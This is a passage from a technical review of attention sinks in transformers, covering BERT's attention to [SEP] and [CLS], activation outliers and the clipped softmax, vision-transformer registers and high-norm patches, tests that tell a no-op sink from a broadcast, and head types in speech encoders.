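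A vector's length doesn't reflect its direction, so two large contributions could cancel out. The measure still does better than raw attention on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues used each measure to match words with their translations in a German-to-English translation model. The best layer had an error rate of 25.0% with contributions and 29.8% with attention weights. The end-of-sentence token in that model also received heavy attention but had short transformed vectors.

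### Letting heads output zero

In the clipped-softmax experiment described earlier, Bondarenko and colleagues changed the model and trained it again, whereas attention maps, gradients and vector lengths describe a model after training. They wanted to make BERT easier to compress, since its extreme activations make compression hard.

"Quantizable Transformers" reports outliers in BERT-base fine-tuned on a natural language inference task. It defines outliers as activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, and records them in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. More than 97% occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. The paper also examines a head that puts almost all its attention on these delimiters, whose value vectors are small. It chose this head because the head's index corresponds to the hidden dimension with the most outliers, which is a weak reason because every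 head reads all 768 dimensions. The head does, however, show the pattern predicted by the no-op account, in which a head attends to delimiters to leave the token representations nearly unchanged.

Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the outliers to the ever wider gap between logits that the softmax needs to push weights towards zero. They trace this gap to heads with nothing to add, which put nearly all their attention on a few common tokens with small value vectors. Layer normalisation shrinks large values before they reach these heads, so the previous feed-forward network has to produce an extreme value to create the gap.

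The clipped softmax breaks this chain, because a finite gap is enough to produce a zero. Its full formula is

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\text{softmax}(s) + \gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

A γ below 0 produces the exact zeros, and a ζ above 1 turns large weights into exactly 1. The table gives perplexity for several settings that Bondarenko and colleagues tried, before and after rounding the model's numbers to 8 bits. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about masked words, so lower is better.

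| Softmax | γ | ζ | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped at one | 0 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 741 | 1,469 |
| Clipped slightly at zero | −0.003 | 1 | 4.46 | 688 | 636 |
| Clipped at zero | −0.03 | 1 | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |
| Clipped at both ends | −0.03 | 1.03 | 4.43 | 22 | 4.56 |

The 8-bit column shows why outliers matter in practice. Eight bits allow only 256 values. If these have to cover the range from −735 to 735, they are almost 6 apart, so most ordinary activations round to zero.

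This is stronger evidence than an attention map, which can show that outliers and attention to [SEP] occur together but can't rule out a common cause. Here only the softmax changed, and the outliers nearly disappeared only under the settings expected from the hypothesis. Clipping at one made no difference, and neither did setting γ to −0.003, which removes only weights below 0.003, less than half of what each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens.

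The clipping experiment gives less evidence about what attention to [SEP] is for. A head that used [SEP]'s content would also need to push its other weights towards zero, so clipping would help it just as much. Bondarenko and colleagues also tried a more informative change, in which they left the softmax alone and gave each head a gate that multiplies its output for each token by a learned number between 0 and 1. The gate lets a head add almost nothing without using [SEP]. With this change, the largest activation fell to about 39, with a perplexity of 4.45. This supports the idea that the outliers come from heads learning to add nothing.

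Neither change shows that sinks and outliers are the same thing. Bondarenko and colleagues still found partial no-op patterns in the retrained models, without the extreme activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also finds a strong sink without large outliers in causal decoders. Clipping doesn't help every model. It raised the perplexity of OPT, a causal decoder, from 15.84 to 16.29, and Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for the increase.

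### BERT on source code

Source code seems to be an exception to the pattern. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained BERT-base from scratch on about 165,000 pieces of Java code using BERT's two original training tasks. They report average attention of 0 to 0.10 for [CLS] and [SEP], compared with 0 to 0.6 in English, and conclude that BERT attends little to these tokens in code.

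The Java scores are not directly comparable with those for English. The Java study divided the attention to each special token by the number of times it occurs, while Clark and colleagues added up the attention to both [SEP]s. If each Java input also had two [SEP]s, adding the attention to both would double the top of the range from 0.10 to 0.20, still far below the English figure. But 0.10 for a single token is about 13 times what it would get if attention were spread evenly over an input of 128 tokens. The Java model may therefore have weaker sinks rather than none.

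Sharma and Fard also found that identifiers, such as variable and class names, receive 30 to 45% of attention in most layers. This must be a total for all identifiers, because four or more of them couldn't each receive 30%. Identifiers are among the most common tokens in code, so this total may not be far above chance. In the last layer, separators such as semicolons and brackets receive the most attention, which resembles the attention to full stops and commas in late layers for English text.

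*Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) found much clearer sinks in CodeBERT, which was trained on paired code and natural language. Across 5,000 snippets each of Java and Python, the model's start and end tokens, the equivalents of [CLS] and [SEP], received higher average attention than any other kind of token. The start token received the most attention in layers 2 to 4, and attention to the end token peaked in layers 5 to 7. Attention to the start token then rose again until layer 10, so the order only partly matches BERT's.

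Saad and Sharma also applied Kobayashi and colleagues' measure and found that the two special tokens contributed less than identifiers and code symbols, as the no-op account predicts. CodeBERT follows RoBERTa's training method, which omits next-sentence prediction, so these sinks probably don't require that task.

The sinks therefore persist when the input is code. It is unclear why they are weaker in the Java model, because the two models differ in both training data and objective. One possible reason is the Java model's smaller, code-only training set. Another is that heads attend less to [SEP] because code has many separators of its own that can serve the same purpose, but testing this would require the value vectors of those separators in the Java model.

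### What fine-tuning changes

BERT's attention sinks mostly keep their order across layers after fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues compared BERT before and after fine-tuning on seven language tasks. In every task, earlier layers still favoured [CLS] and later layers [SEP]. Attention changed most in the last two layers for all but one task. Some heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words than before, but this attention was negligible compared with that given to [CLS] and [SEP]. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the columns in BERT's attention maps generally come from pre-training.

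More surprisingly, they found that [CLS] itself gives the most last-layer attention to [SEP] on four of the seven tasks and to punctuation on the other three. The classifier reads the final [CLS] vector, so one might expect [CLS] to use the last layer to collect content. If attention to these tokens acts as a no-op, [CLS] may have collected most of what it needs before the last layer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the broad last-layer attention from [CLS] that Clark and colleagues found, because their BERT was not fine-tuned and a token can receive the highest weight without receiving most of the attention.

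Similar attention patterns appear in recent models that turn sentences into single vectors. *JTCSE* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of BERT-like models focus on [SEP] or the final punctuation mark rather than [CLS], and argues that this harms methods that represent a sentence by its [CLS] vector. But other tokens could ignore [CLS] without making its vector a worse summary, because that vector depends on what [CLS] itself attends to.

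### Early attention to [CLS]

The evidence that attention serves as a no-op is much weaker for [CLS] than for [SEP]. Clark and colleagues don't report separate gradient results for [CLS], and over 97% of Bondarenko and colleagues' outliers are at delimiters, which don't include [CLS]. Their outlier counts and example head also concern delimiters in the late layers of trained BERT, whereas attention to [CLS] is strongest in the early layers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS] contributes little relative to the attention it receives, but the correlation of −0.34 is about half as strong as for [SEP].

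In BERT's first layer, [CLS] always has the same token, position and segment vectors, so its value vector in a given head is identical for every text. Attention to [CLS] in this layer therefore can't bring in information about the text. It can add either almost nothing or a fixed vector, and measuring the length of the value vector in each head would show which. From the second layer on, [CLS] can contain information from the rest of the input, so attention to it could also pass a summary of the input to other tokens.

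Ruscio and colleagues instead explain sinks as reference points that help keep token vectors in a common coordinate system. They propose that in BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, the start token serves this purpose in early layers and the end token in later ones. As evidence, they report that in a middle layer of XLM-RoBERTa, updates point in almost the same direction as the sink's value vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

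This doesn't distinguish their account from a no-op, because cosine similarity ignores length. A head that gives almost all its attention to [SEP] will usually produce an update in the direction of [SEP]'s value vector, even if that vector is tiny. Ruscio and colleagues also found only very weak sinks in the early layers of XLM-RoBERTa, so the proposed role of the start token has less support than that of the end token.

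### Newer encoders

There appears to be no head-by-head study of sinks in ModernBERT, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* focuses on BERT and RoBERTa when it discusses text encoders. ModernBERT would be a useful test because some of its layers let each token attend only to nearby tokens. In a long text, most tokens in those layers can't attend to [CLS] or the final [SEP]. If heads use [SEP] as a no-op, heads in those layers should attend to something closer instead, such as a full stop with a small value vector. If heads attend to [SEP] because it marks the end of a segment, we would expect no local substitute.

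## Attention to [CLS], background patches and registers in vision transformers

A ViT's input contains no [SEP] or punctuation, so a head with nothing to add can attend only to [CLS] or the patches. Large ViTs use both for this purpose, at different depths.

### From [CLS] to the patches

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recorded which token receives the most attention in each layer for each image. In DINOv2-L (Large), DINOv2-G (Giant) and OpenCLIP-L (an open reproduction of CLIP), that token is usually [CLS] in the early layers and a patch in the deeper ones. EVA Giant and OpenAI's own CLIP also show this shift, though it is clearer in EVA than in CLIP.

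In BERT's later layers, the attention sinks are [SEP] and punctuation, which occur in nearly every text. The sinks in a ViT's later layers vary in position from image to image, so the network has to mark a suitable patch in each one.

Only some heads form attention sinks. In DINOv2-L, certain heads have a sink in nearly 80% of images, while adjacent heads never have one. Averaging attention maps over a whole layer would hide this difference.

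### Background patches as a no-op

Bondarenko and colleagues repeated their BERT analysis on ViT-S/16, a small model with 22 million parameters. Its largest activations appear in layers 10 and 11, mostly on patches with little content, such as background. Across the ImageNet validation set, these activations are concentrated at the edges of the image, where the main subject rarely appears. A head in layer 12 gives most of its attention to the same patches, whose value vectors are clearly shorter than those of other patches.

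This resembles what Bondarenko and colleagues found for [SEP] in BERT, except that the values are not as close to zero. The researchers suggest that the vision transformer may be too small, or its training too short, for the values to shrink further.

A background patch that acts as an attention sink can still supply most of a head's output when its value vector is short, although the output is smaller than usual. Suppose the patch takes 90% of the attention and its value vector is a third as long as the others'. If the other value vectors have length 1, the patch contributes a vector of length 0.30, and all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.10. The patch would contribute less than the other tokens only if its value vector were less than a ninth as long as theirs.

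The retraining results are also less clear for the ViT. The table compares the ordinary softmax with the clipped softmax and the gate that worked for BERT. The models in the last three rows also have a layer normalisation directly after the step that turns pixels into patch vectors.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Largest activation | Accuracy at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 80.8% | 359 | 69.2% |
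| Clipped softmax | 80.2% | 69 | 78.7% |
| Gated heads | 80.6% | 86 | 79.2% |
| Ordinary softmax, normalised patches | 81.0% | 81 | 79.6% |
| Clipped softmax, normalised patches | 80.9% | 74 | 79.8% |
| Gated heads, normalised patches | 81.0% | 80 | 79.8% |

Normalising the patches shrinks the outliers about as much as changing the attention does, and once the patches are normalised, neither change to the attention shrinks them much further. The clipping in the fifth row removes only weights below 0.0001, about a fiftieth of each token's weight under uniform attention. Bondarenko and colleagues tried the normalisation because they noticed large values in the patch vectors before any head acted on them. Heads with nothing to add may therefore amplify outliers in a ViT, but they are not the only source. The case that the softmax causes the outliers is stronger for BERT.

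Clipping can also lower a ViT's accuracy. In another set of runs, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 70.3% with the setting that removed BERT's outliers, which sets attention weights below about 3% to zero. At that setting, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 35 or more patches outputs nothing. ViTs trained on labels have many heads that attend broadly in their late layers, which could explain the loss.

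### Background patches as storage

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied the same kind of patch in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. At the output of DINOv2-G, most patch vectors have a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceed 150, or about six in an image of 256 patches. These high-norm patches emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They tend to look very much like their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall do.

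To find out what the patches contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a single token's vector as input. A probe predicted the position of ordinary patches in the image with 41.7% accuracy and that of high-norm patches with 22.8%. High-norm patches were also worse for reconstructing their own pixels, but they were better for recognising what the whole image showed. On photographs of aircraft, a probe classified the aircraft type correctly from 79.1% of high-norm patches, compared with 17.1% of ordinary patches and 87.3% of [CLS] tokens. The advantage over ordinary patches varies a great deal between datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy was 69.0% for high-norm patches and 65.8% for ordinary ones.

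They conclude that large ViTs recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes are good evidence of storage but provide little evidence of retrieval, because a probe reads the patch's vector in the residual stream, while other tokens receive only what a head's value matrix passes on. A patch could hold a good summary of the image and still have a value vector near zero in every head that attends to it.

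OpenCLIP may be such a case. Darcet and colleagues noticed that its high-norm patches stand out in the keys and queries but not in the values, as if the value matrix filtered them out. If it does, the storage and no-op readings could both be true of the same patch. The summary might even be a by-product, because a patch that drops its own content and takes in content from everywhere will come to describe the image, whether or not any head uses that description.

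They gave the model extra tokens to use, called registers. These have learned starting vectors, and the model processes them along with the patches and discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, no patch had an unusually high norm. In DINOv2, the high norms and the summary both moved to the registers. A probe on a single register identified 71.1% of aircraft, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same model trained without registers. Ordinary patches held about as much information as before.

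Registers helped most with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches. On one set of photographs, they raised its success rate with DINOv2 from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, the rate fell slightly. The OpenCLIP test used the model's value vectors, which probably contained few artifacts for registers to remove.

### Register neurons

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a few neurons (hidden units of the feed-forward network) mark certain patches as sinks. In OpenCLIP-B, the norms of some patches jump after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and [CLS] immediately begins to attend strongly to those patches. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer are consistently very active on them. The same happens in layer 17 of 24 in DINOv2-L, with fewer than 25 neurons. Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed this order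 of events for both BERT and ViTs.

Jiang and colleagues also moved the sinks. For each of these register neurons, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had the high norm and received the attention from [CLS]. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even with activations as high as those of the register neurons. The register neurons therefore determine where the sink lies, and a patch doesn't need to show background to become a sink.

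A further experiment gives stronger evidence than the probes that a patch loses its local information when it becomes a sink, because the researchers chose which patches became sinks. Text written across an object misled CLIP into naming the text instead of the object on 50.5% of the test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the sinks onto the text, the rate dropped to 7.5%, about the same as when they masked the text in the image.

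They then added a blank token to models trained without registers and moved the sinks to it. With this test-time register, LOST's success rate with DINOv2-L rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers.

In the most informative test of the storage reading, Jiang and colleagues removed the sinks. Setting the register neurons of OpenCLIP-B to zero cut its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, so the model does depend on its sinks. They then gave each head one extra key and value to attend to, fixed at the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%.

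A fixed value can't carry any information about the image being classified, so this model can do this task without its other tokens retrieving a summary of the image from the sink, even if the sink contains one. The experiment doesn't show whether the fixed value is close to zero and serves only to let heads do nothing, or is a full-sized vector that many tokens have to receive. Repeating the test with the value set to zero would distinguish the two.

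### How general the effect is

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the probes on more models. The probes predicted the ImageNet category more accurately from a high-norm patch than from an ordinary one in DINOv2-G (68.3% vs. 50.0%), the label-trained DeiT3-M (79.0% vs. 69.2%) and OpenCLIP-B (69.5% vs. 59.2%). In DINOv2-S, the difference was just over 1 point. The study counted the top 2% of patches by norm as outliers in every model, but DINOv2-S has no separate high-norm group, so its "outliers" are only the upper end of a normal range.

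Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patches in only the three largest of six DINOv2 models, but also in the smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT models they tested. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirm that model size alone does not determine whether these patches appear. OpenCLIP-B is at least as badly affected as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, whereas DINOv2-B and the original DINO are unaffected.

The loss of local information is less consistent. High-norm patches were worse for reconstructing pixels in all four models, but for predicting position they were barely worse in DeiT3-M (7.1% to 7.5%) and slightly better in OpenCLIP-B (8.2% to 6.8%).

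Baxevanakis and colleagues also object that a patch can draw a lot of attention without having a high norm. The point holds in general, because a token has one norm at a given layer but can receive different amounts of attention from different heads. Their example, DINOv2-L, is doubtful, because they measured norms at the output of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest norms in DINOv2-L drop there, so they measured one layer earlier. The patches may well have had high norms in the layers where heads began to attend to them.

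The pattern does not hold in Swin and PVT, which merge patches into progressively coarser grids and have no [CLS]. In the PVT model, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones at predicting the category. A probe located them with 100% accuracy, but that score would be trivial if the token with the highest norm were always in the same place. In the Swin model, high-norm tokens had a 2-point advantage. The storage effect is well supported for several plain ViTs, but it isn't a property of every vision transformer.

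High-norm patches hold little information about their own square of the image but a lot about the image as a whole, which complicates a common definition of attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* treats low information content as an essential property of a sink, so whether these patches qualify depends on which kind of information is meant. Defining a sink only by the attention it receives avoids this problem.

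### Telling a no-op from a broadcast

Fesser and colleagues turned the two readings into measurable definitions. They call token *s* an ε-sink for a group of tokens if every token in the group gives it at least 1 − ε of its attention. The sink acts as a no-op if its value vector is near zero, so that the head adds almost nothing to those tokens. It acts as a broadcast if its value vector has an ordinary size, so that those tokens all receive nearly the same update.

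They describe the no-op as adaptive because a head can do nothing for some tokens and work normally for others. DeiT's patch-below head, which attends to [CLS] instead for patches in the bottom row of the image, would be an example if [CLS] has a small value vector in that head.

A head could in principle also produce a zero output by attending to several full-sized values that cancel out. Fesser and colleagues prove that this can't happen with a strong sink. Suppose the head's output for each token in the group has length δ or less, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

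$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

The proof starts with a token that places a share 1 − ε of its attention on the sink. Its output is (1 − ε)v_s plus a remainder from the other tokens. The remainder has length at most εV, because those tokens receive only ε of the attention. If the output has length at most δ, the sink's term has length at most δ + εV, and dividing by 1 − ε gives the bound. A larger share for the sink tightens the bound.

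With V = 8 and δ = 0.1, a sink that gets 99% of the attention can have a value vector at most 0.18 long, about 2% of the maximum. If the sink gets only 50%, the bound is 8.2, which is above the maximum and so adds no constraint. The lemma is therefore most useful for heads that put nearly all their attention on the sink, since cancellation remains possible with weaker sinks.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a one-head model on an adaptive no-op task, in which the head had to add nothing to some tokens and make a large change to the rest. The head put 99.3% of its attention on a spare token for the first group and 1.2% for the second. This spare token acted as a sink that added almost nothing. At full attention, its contribution had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for an ordinary token. Setting its value to zero made no difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the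 error from 0.02 to 0.50.

A broadcast leaves a different trace. If almost all the attention goes to *s*, the head's output for token *i* is about α_is v_s. Suppose three tokens give the sink 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 of their attention, and its value vector is (3, 4). Ignoring the small remainder, the three outputs form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.70 & 3.60 \\ 2.85 & 3.80 \\ 2.97 & 3.96 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 \\ 0.95 \\ 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

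Every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank 1. Because the remainder keeps real outputs from being exactly rank 1, Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For example, singular values of 10 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.01, and two equal singular values give 2.

The test must measure both the length of the sink's value vector and the rank of the update. Rank alone is not enough, because a sink whose value vector is tiny but still outweighs the rest of the output would also give a nearly rank-1 update, though one too small to matter.

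As in the last layer of MoCo-v3, a broadcast shifts all the patches together, so it doesn't by itself make them more alike.

### Two groups of sinks in DINOv2-G

Fesser and colleagues applied the test to the sinks in DINOv2-G and found two separate groups. They then changed either the sink's value or the attention to it in pretrained ViTs, and measured how far the patch vectors in the final layer moved.

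| | Low-value group | Rank-1 group |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | early to middle | deeper |
| Length of the sink's value | under 0.2 of the baseline | ordinary |
| Effect of setting the value to zero | small | large |
| Effect of using the sink's value from another image | small | much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Effect of using an ordinary token's value | large | large |
| Effect of removing attention to the sink | large | large |

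The low-value group behaves like a no-op. Zeroing its values changes little because they are already close to zero. Removing attention to the group is harmful because the softmax then redistributes that attention to other tokens, whose values are of normal size. If [SEP] is a no-op, removing attention to it could harm BERT in the same way.

Later layers use what the rank-1 group supplies, since zeroing the value changes the result. But substituting the value from another image works nearly as well as keeping the original. In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, the broadcast vector is therefore largely the same for every image, and the sink works more like a learned constant than a source of information about the image. This agrees with the fixed keys and values that restored OpenCLIP's accuracy. Some image content may still get through, because the swap had a small effect.

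Attention can broadcast content. In a second artificial task, a two-layer model had to copy information from one selected token to all the others. Replacing that token's value in the second layer with the one from another input shifted every output towards the other input's correct answer. Trained ViTs could have learned to use sinks this way, but the ones tested mostly had not. The evidence therefore supports only part of the storage interpretation. High-norm patches contain a summary of the image, but there is little evidence that other patches read it.

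The two groups roughly follow the shift in attention from [CLS] to patches with depth. Low-value sinks are common in the layers where [CLS] draws the most attention, and rank-1 sinks are common in the later layers where patches do. This doesn't show that every [CLS] sink is a no-op, but it casts some doubt on the idea that attention to background patches in late layers is a no-op. Bondarenko and colleagues' example is in the last layer of ViT-S, and its value vectors are shorter than usual but not close to zero, so it could be a weak broadcast.

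### What registers and gates change

When DINOv2-G is trained with four registers, they take nearly all the attention that goes to sink patches and [CLS] in the model without registers. Fesser and colleagues found that the register sinks fall into the same two groups. Most have very short value vectors, and a smaller number have value vectors of ordinary length and produce rank-1 updates. Adding registers therefore moves both kinds of sink off the image patches but doesn't eliminate them.

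A gate should make the no-op unnecessary, because it lets a head scale its output to zero. Fesser and colleagues trained four ViT-L models for 50 epochs with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. One was ordinary, and one had gates. A third had a separate pathway that pools all the tokens into one vector and adds it to each token. Its training also penalized whatever attention adds equally to all tokens. The fourth had both the gates and the pathway.

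| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Shared pathway | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gates and shared pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

With gates, the no-op sinks disappear, as expected, but broadcast sinks unexpectedly increase forty-fold. Fesser and colleagues infer that once heads can suppress themselves directly, the model does more of its shared computation through sinks.

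Another possible explanation is that some of the sinks counted as broadcasts belong to gated heads that do nothing. In these counts, a sink is a broadcast if its value vector is at least half the ordinary length, whatever the rank of the update. But the gate acts after the values have been combined, so a head can attend to a token with a full-sized value and the gate can then shrink the result. Measuring the updates after the gate would show how many of the 3.80 are of this kind.

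The fall in no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0 per image is weak evidence, because each model comes from a single training run and the result depends on the counting rule. That rule requires 90% of the tokens to give at least half their attention to the same token. If all the tokens must do so, the ordinary model has at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image to begin with, though broadcast sinks still rise from 0.02 to 1.56. Both rules also miss the most adaptive heads. They would not count a head that did nothing for 60% of the patches and useful work for the rest, or DeiT's patch-below head, which needs its fallback for only 14 of 196 patches.

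A model with fewer sinks isn't necessarily better. The model with the shared pathway alone had the fewest sinks and was the least accurate, though it also started training with different scaling factors in its layers, which may have contributed. In a separate set of LeJEPA runs, with three models of each type, registers left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but raised a pixel-labelling score from 0.44 to 0.50. Gates that scale each head as a whole raised it to 0.48, and registers and gates together raised it to 0.52. Pixel labelling uses the patch vectors, so one would expect gains there if sinks damage the patches they occupy.

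### Whether the test would work on BERT

Some of the evidence for BERT and for ViTs is of the same kind, but the most decisive evidence exists only for ViTs.

| Evidence | BERT | ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens draw attention, by layer | [CLS], then [SEP], then punctuation | [CLS], then patches |
| Length of the sink's value vector | short for [SEP], less clearly so for [CLS] | near zero for some sinks, ordinary for others |
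| Retraining with a clipped softmax or gates | outliers nearly vanish | outliers shrink, but normalising the patches does as much |
| Moving a sink by editing neurons | no known test | the attention follows |
| Rank of the update | no known test | close to 1 for the deeper sinks in DINOv2-G |
| Zeroing or swapping the sink's value | no known test | separates no-op from broadcast |

Fesser and colleagues credit Clark and colleagues with the idea that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, but they ran their own test only on ViTs and small artificial models. No one appears to have published the same test on BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of [SEP]'s vectors cover the first part of the test. The nearest result for the second part is Ruscio and colleagues' finding that updates in XLM-RoBERTa point in almost the same direction as the sink's value. Kovaleva and colleagues intervened on BERT,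 but they flattened the attention of whole heads, which changes much more than the sink.

The method would need some adjustment. The counting rule requires one token to get at least half of a head's attention, but Clark and colleagues' inputs contain two [SEP] tokens. The rule would miss a head that gave 45% to each, so the two would have to count as one sink. Swapping [CLS] values between texts would change nothing in the first layer, where the [CLS] vector is the same for every text, but zeroing them would still be informative.

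If [SEP] is a no-op, setting its value to zero in the middle layers should barely change BERT's final vectors, while replacing it with an ordinary word's value should change them a lot. If zeroing has a large effect but a [SEP] value from another text works as well as the original, then BERT uses [SEP] to broadcast a constant. Existing evidence suggests that [SEP] is more likely to be a no-op, but either result is plausible for early attention to [CLS].

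## Speech encoders and masked diffusion models as further tests

BERT and the ViT are only two models, so a head type could appear in both by coincidence. Other bidirectional encoders can test this because each keeps some of what the two have in common and changes the rest. If offset heads also form in a speech model, they don't depend on words or an image grid, and if sinks form there, they don't depend on a [CLS] or [SEP] token.

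| Models | What they share with BERT | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech encoders | two-way attention, filling in masked input | sound instead of text, no special tokens |
| Masked diffusion language models | text, two-way attention, predicting masked tokens | 7 to 8 billion parameters, rotary positions, many runs on one changing text |
| Image diffusion transformers | two-way attention | removing noise from images, with image and text tokens together |

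All of these models also use the softmax, so they can't separate its effects from those of two-way attention.

### Head types in speech encoders

Yang and colleagues trained three 12-layer encoders on recorded English. The input is a series of frames, each describing a short stretch of sound. Neighbouring frames are so alike that a model could fill in a single missing frame by copying the one beside it. The researchers therefore masked runs of 3, 6 and 9 frames, using one length for each model, and kept the rest of the training the same.

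All three models developed global, vertical and diagonal heads, which roughly match the broad heads, sink heads and offset or neighbourhood heads of BERT and ViTs. Each type is about equally common at every depth, whereas offset heads in BERT and ViTs are mostly in the first half of the network.

The sharpest diagonal heads attend to a frame to the left or right of the current frame, never to the current frame itself, and the displacement grows with mask length. The middle frame of a 3-frame mask is two steps from the nearest visible frame, and that of a 9-frame mask is five steps away, so a head has to attend further away to get useful information. Because only the mask length changed, this is good evidence that the training objective affects which displacement an offset head learns.

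Masking may also explain why BERT's heads put little attention on the current token, while the label-trained ViT that Li and colleagues studied has an important strict local head. A masked token's own vector holds no information about the missing token, but a label-trained ViT receives every patch. If this explanation is right, MAE and BEiT should have fewer strict local heads than label-trained ViTs.

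Other diagonal heads have block-shaped maps whose edges tend to fall at the boundaries between phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Yang and colleagues picked one such head from each model by eye and used its map to locate the boundaries. The heads scored 78.2 to 80.0 out of a possible 100, compared with 76.7 for standard acoustic features. BERT's block maps follow sentences, which [SEP] marks in the input. Speech input has no such markers for phonemes, so the speech blocks are more like the ViT blocks that follow regions of an object.

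Vertical heads favour or avoid particular sounds. Some attend to silence from every frame, while others attend to almost everything except silence. Silence is the natural counterpart of [SEP], since it is common and contains no speech. Yang and colleagues did not measure value vectors, however, so it is unclear whether attention to silence is a no-op.

A head that avoids silent frames is easy to mistake for a broad head, because its entropy can be close to the maximum even though its attention depends on content. If 100 of a recording's 500 frames are silent and the head attends equally to the other 400, its entropy is 5.99 nats out of a possible 6.21.

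### Removing heads from speech encoders

Yang and colleagues ranked the heads by each of their three scores and removed them cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring. They then tested how well the model's vectors worked for reconstructing the sound, classifying phonemes and recognising speakers.

Diagonal heads mattered most, and removing the top 24 clearly lowered performance on all three tasks. Removing vertical heads mainly affected speaker recognition, and removing global heads did the least damage. Phoneme accuracy rose when global or vertical heads were removed, perhaps because those heads mix in distant sounds. More than half of the heads could be removed without lowering performance.

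Removing global heads hurt speaker recognition when the classifier received one frame at a time, but much less when it averaged the frames of the whole recording. This suggests that a broad head gives every frame a summary of the recording, including the voice, which a classifier needs less if it does its own averaging. This interpretation fits Clark and colleagues' description of BERT's broad heads as producing a bag of vectors.

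Removing nearly uniform heads in order of entropy harmed speaker recognition less than first removing those with the smallest maximum attention weight. The second method removed more of the heads that put little attention on silence or other particular sounds. Some heads that look barely trained may therefore be doing useful selection.

Content-driven attention seems to add fairly little to phoneme and speaker recognition. In *Input-Independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) trained a six-layer audio encoder whose attention weights were the same for every recording. Five of the 12 heads started as diagonals, offset from two steps left to two steps right. Phoneme accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary attention and 52.5% for the sound features alone, so the input-independent weights kept three quarters of ordinary attention's gain over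 the features. They were slightly better than ordinary attention at recognising speakers from single frames, at 98.6% compared with 98.2%, but speaker accuracy was 88.7% when they started from random values.

These models learned from English. Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, compared an English and a Turkish encoder, each with 36 heads in three layers. Both developed all three head types. They found no more long-range attention between vowels in the Turkish encoder, though one might expect it because the vowel of a Turkish suffix has to match the vowels before it.

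The Turkish heads scored lower on globalness and higher on verticality, but recording length could explain both differences. Each score differs between the languages by 1.07 nats, which is what one would expect if the heads were alike and the English recordings were 2.9 times as long, since e^1.07 ≈ 2.9. Gopinath and Rodriguez note that the English recordings were longer.

Removing diagonal heads again reduced accuracy the most. The English model classified 71.5% of frames correctly with all its heads and about 39% with none. With the diagonal heads removed but others still present, accuracy fell well below 39%. The Turkish model showed the same pattern, although errors in its phoneme labels probably kept accuracy below 50% even with every head in place. The paper does not describe retraining the classifier after each removal, so part of the drop may come from giving it unfamiliar vectors.

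This evidence is less independent than the number of models suggests. Yang and colleagues' three encoders differ only in mask length, the cross-language study used an extension of the same design, and all of the models are based on BERT's idea of filling in masked input. The results show that the head types also appear when the input is sound instead of text, but not whether they would appear under a different training objective.

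### Bright columns without special tokens

The speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 also fills in masked stretches, but it differs a little more from BERT because its contrastive objective compares its output with a learned set of sound codes. Chen and Asgari (2021), in *Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization*, sorted its 12 layers by the attention-map shapes that Kovaleva and colleagues had used for BERT. Layers 2 to 5 and 12 had diagonal maps, while the maps in layers 6 to 11 combined a diagonal with bright columns.

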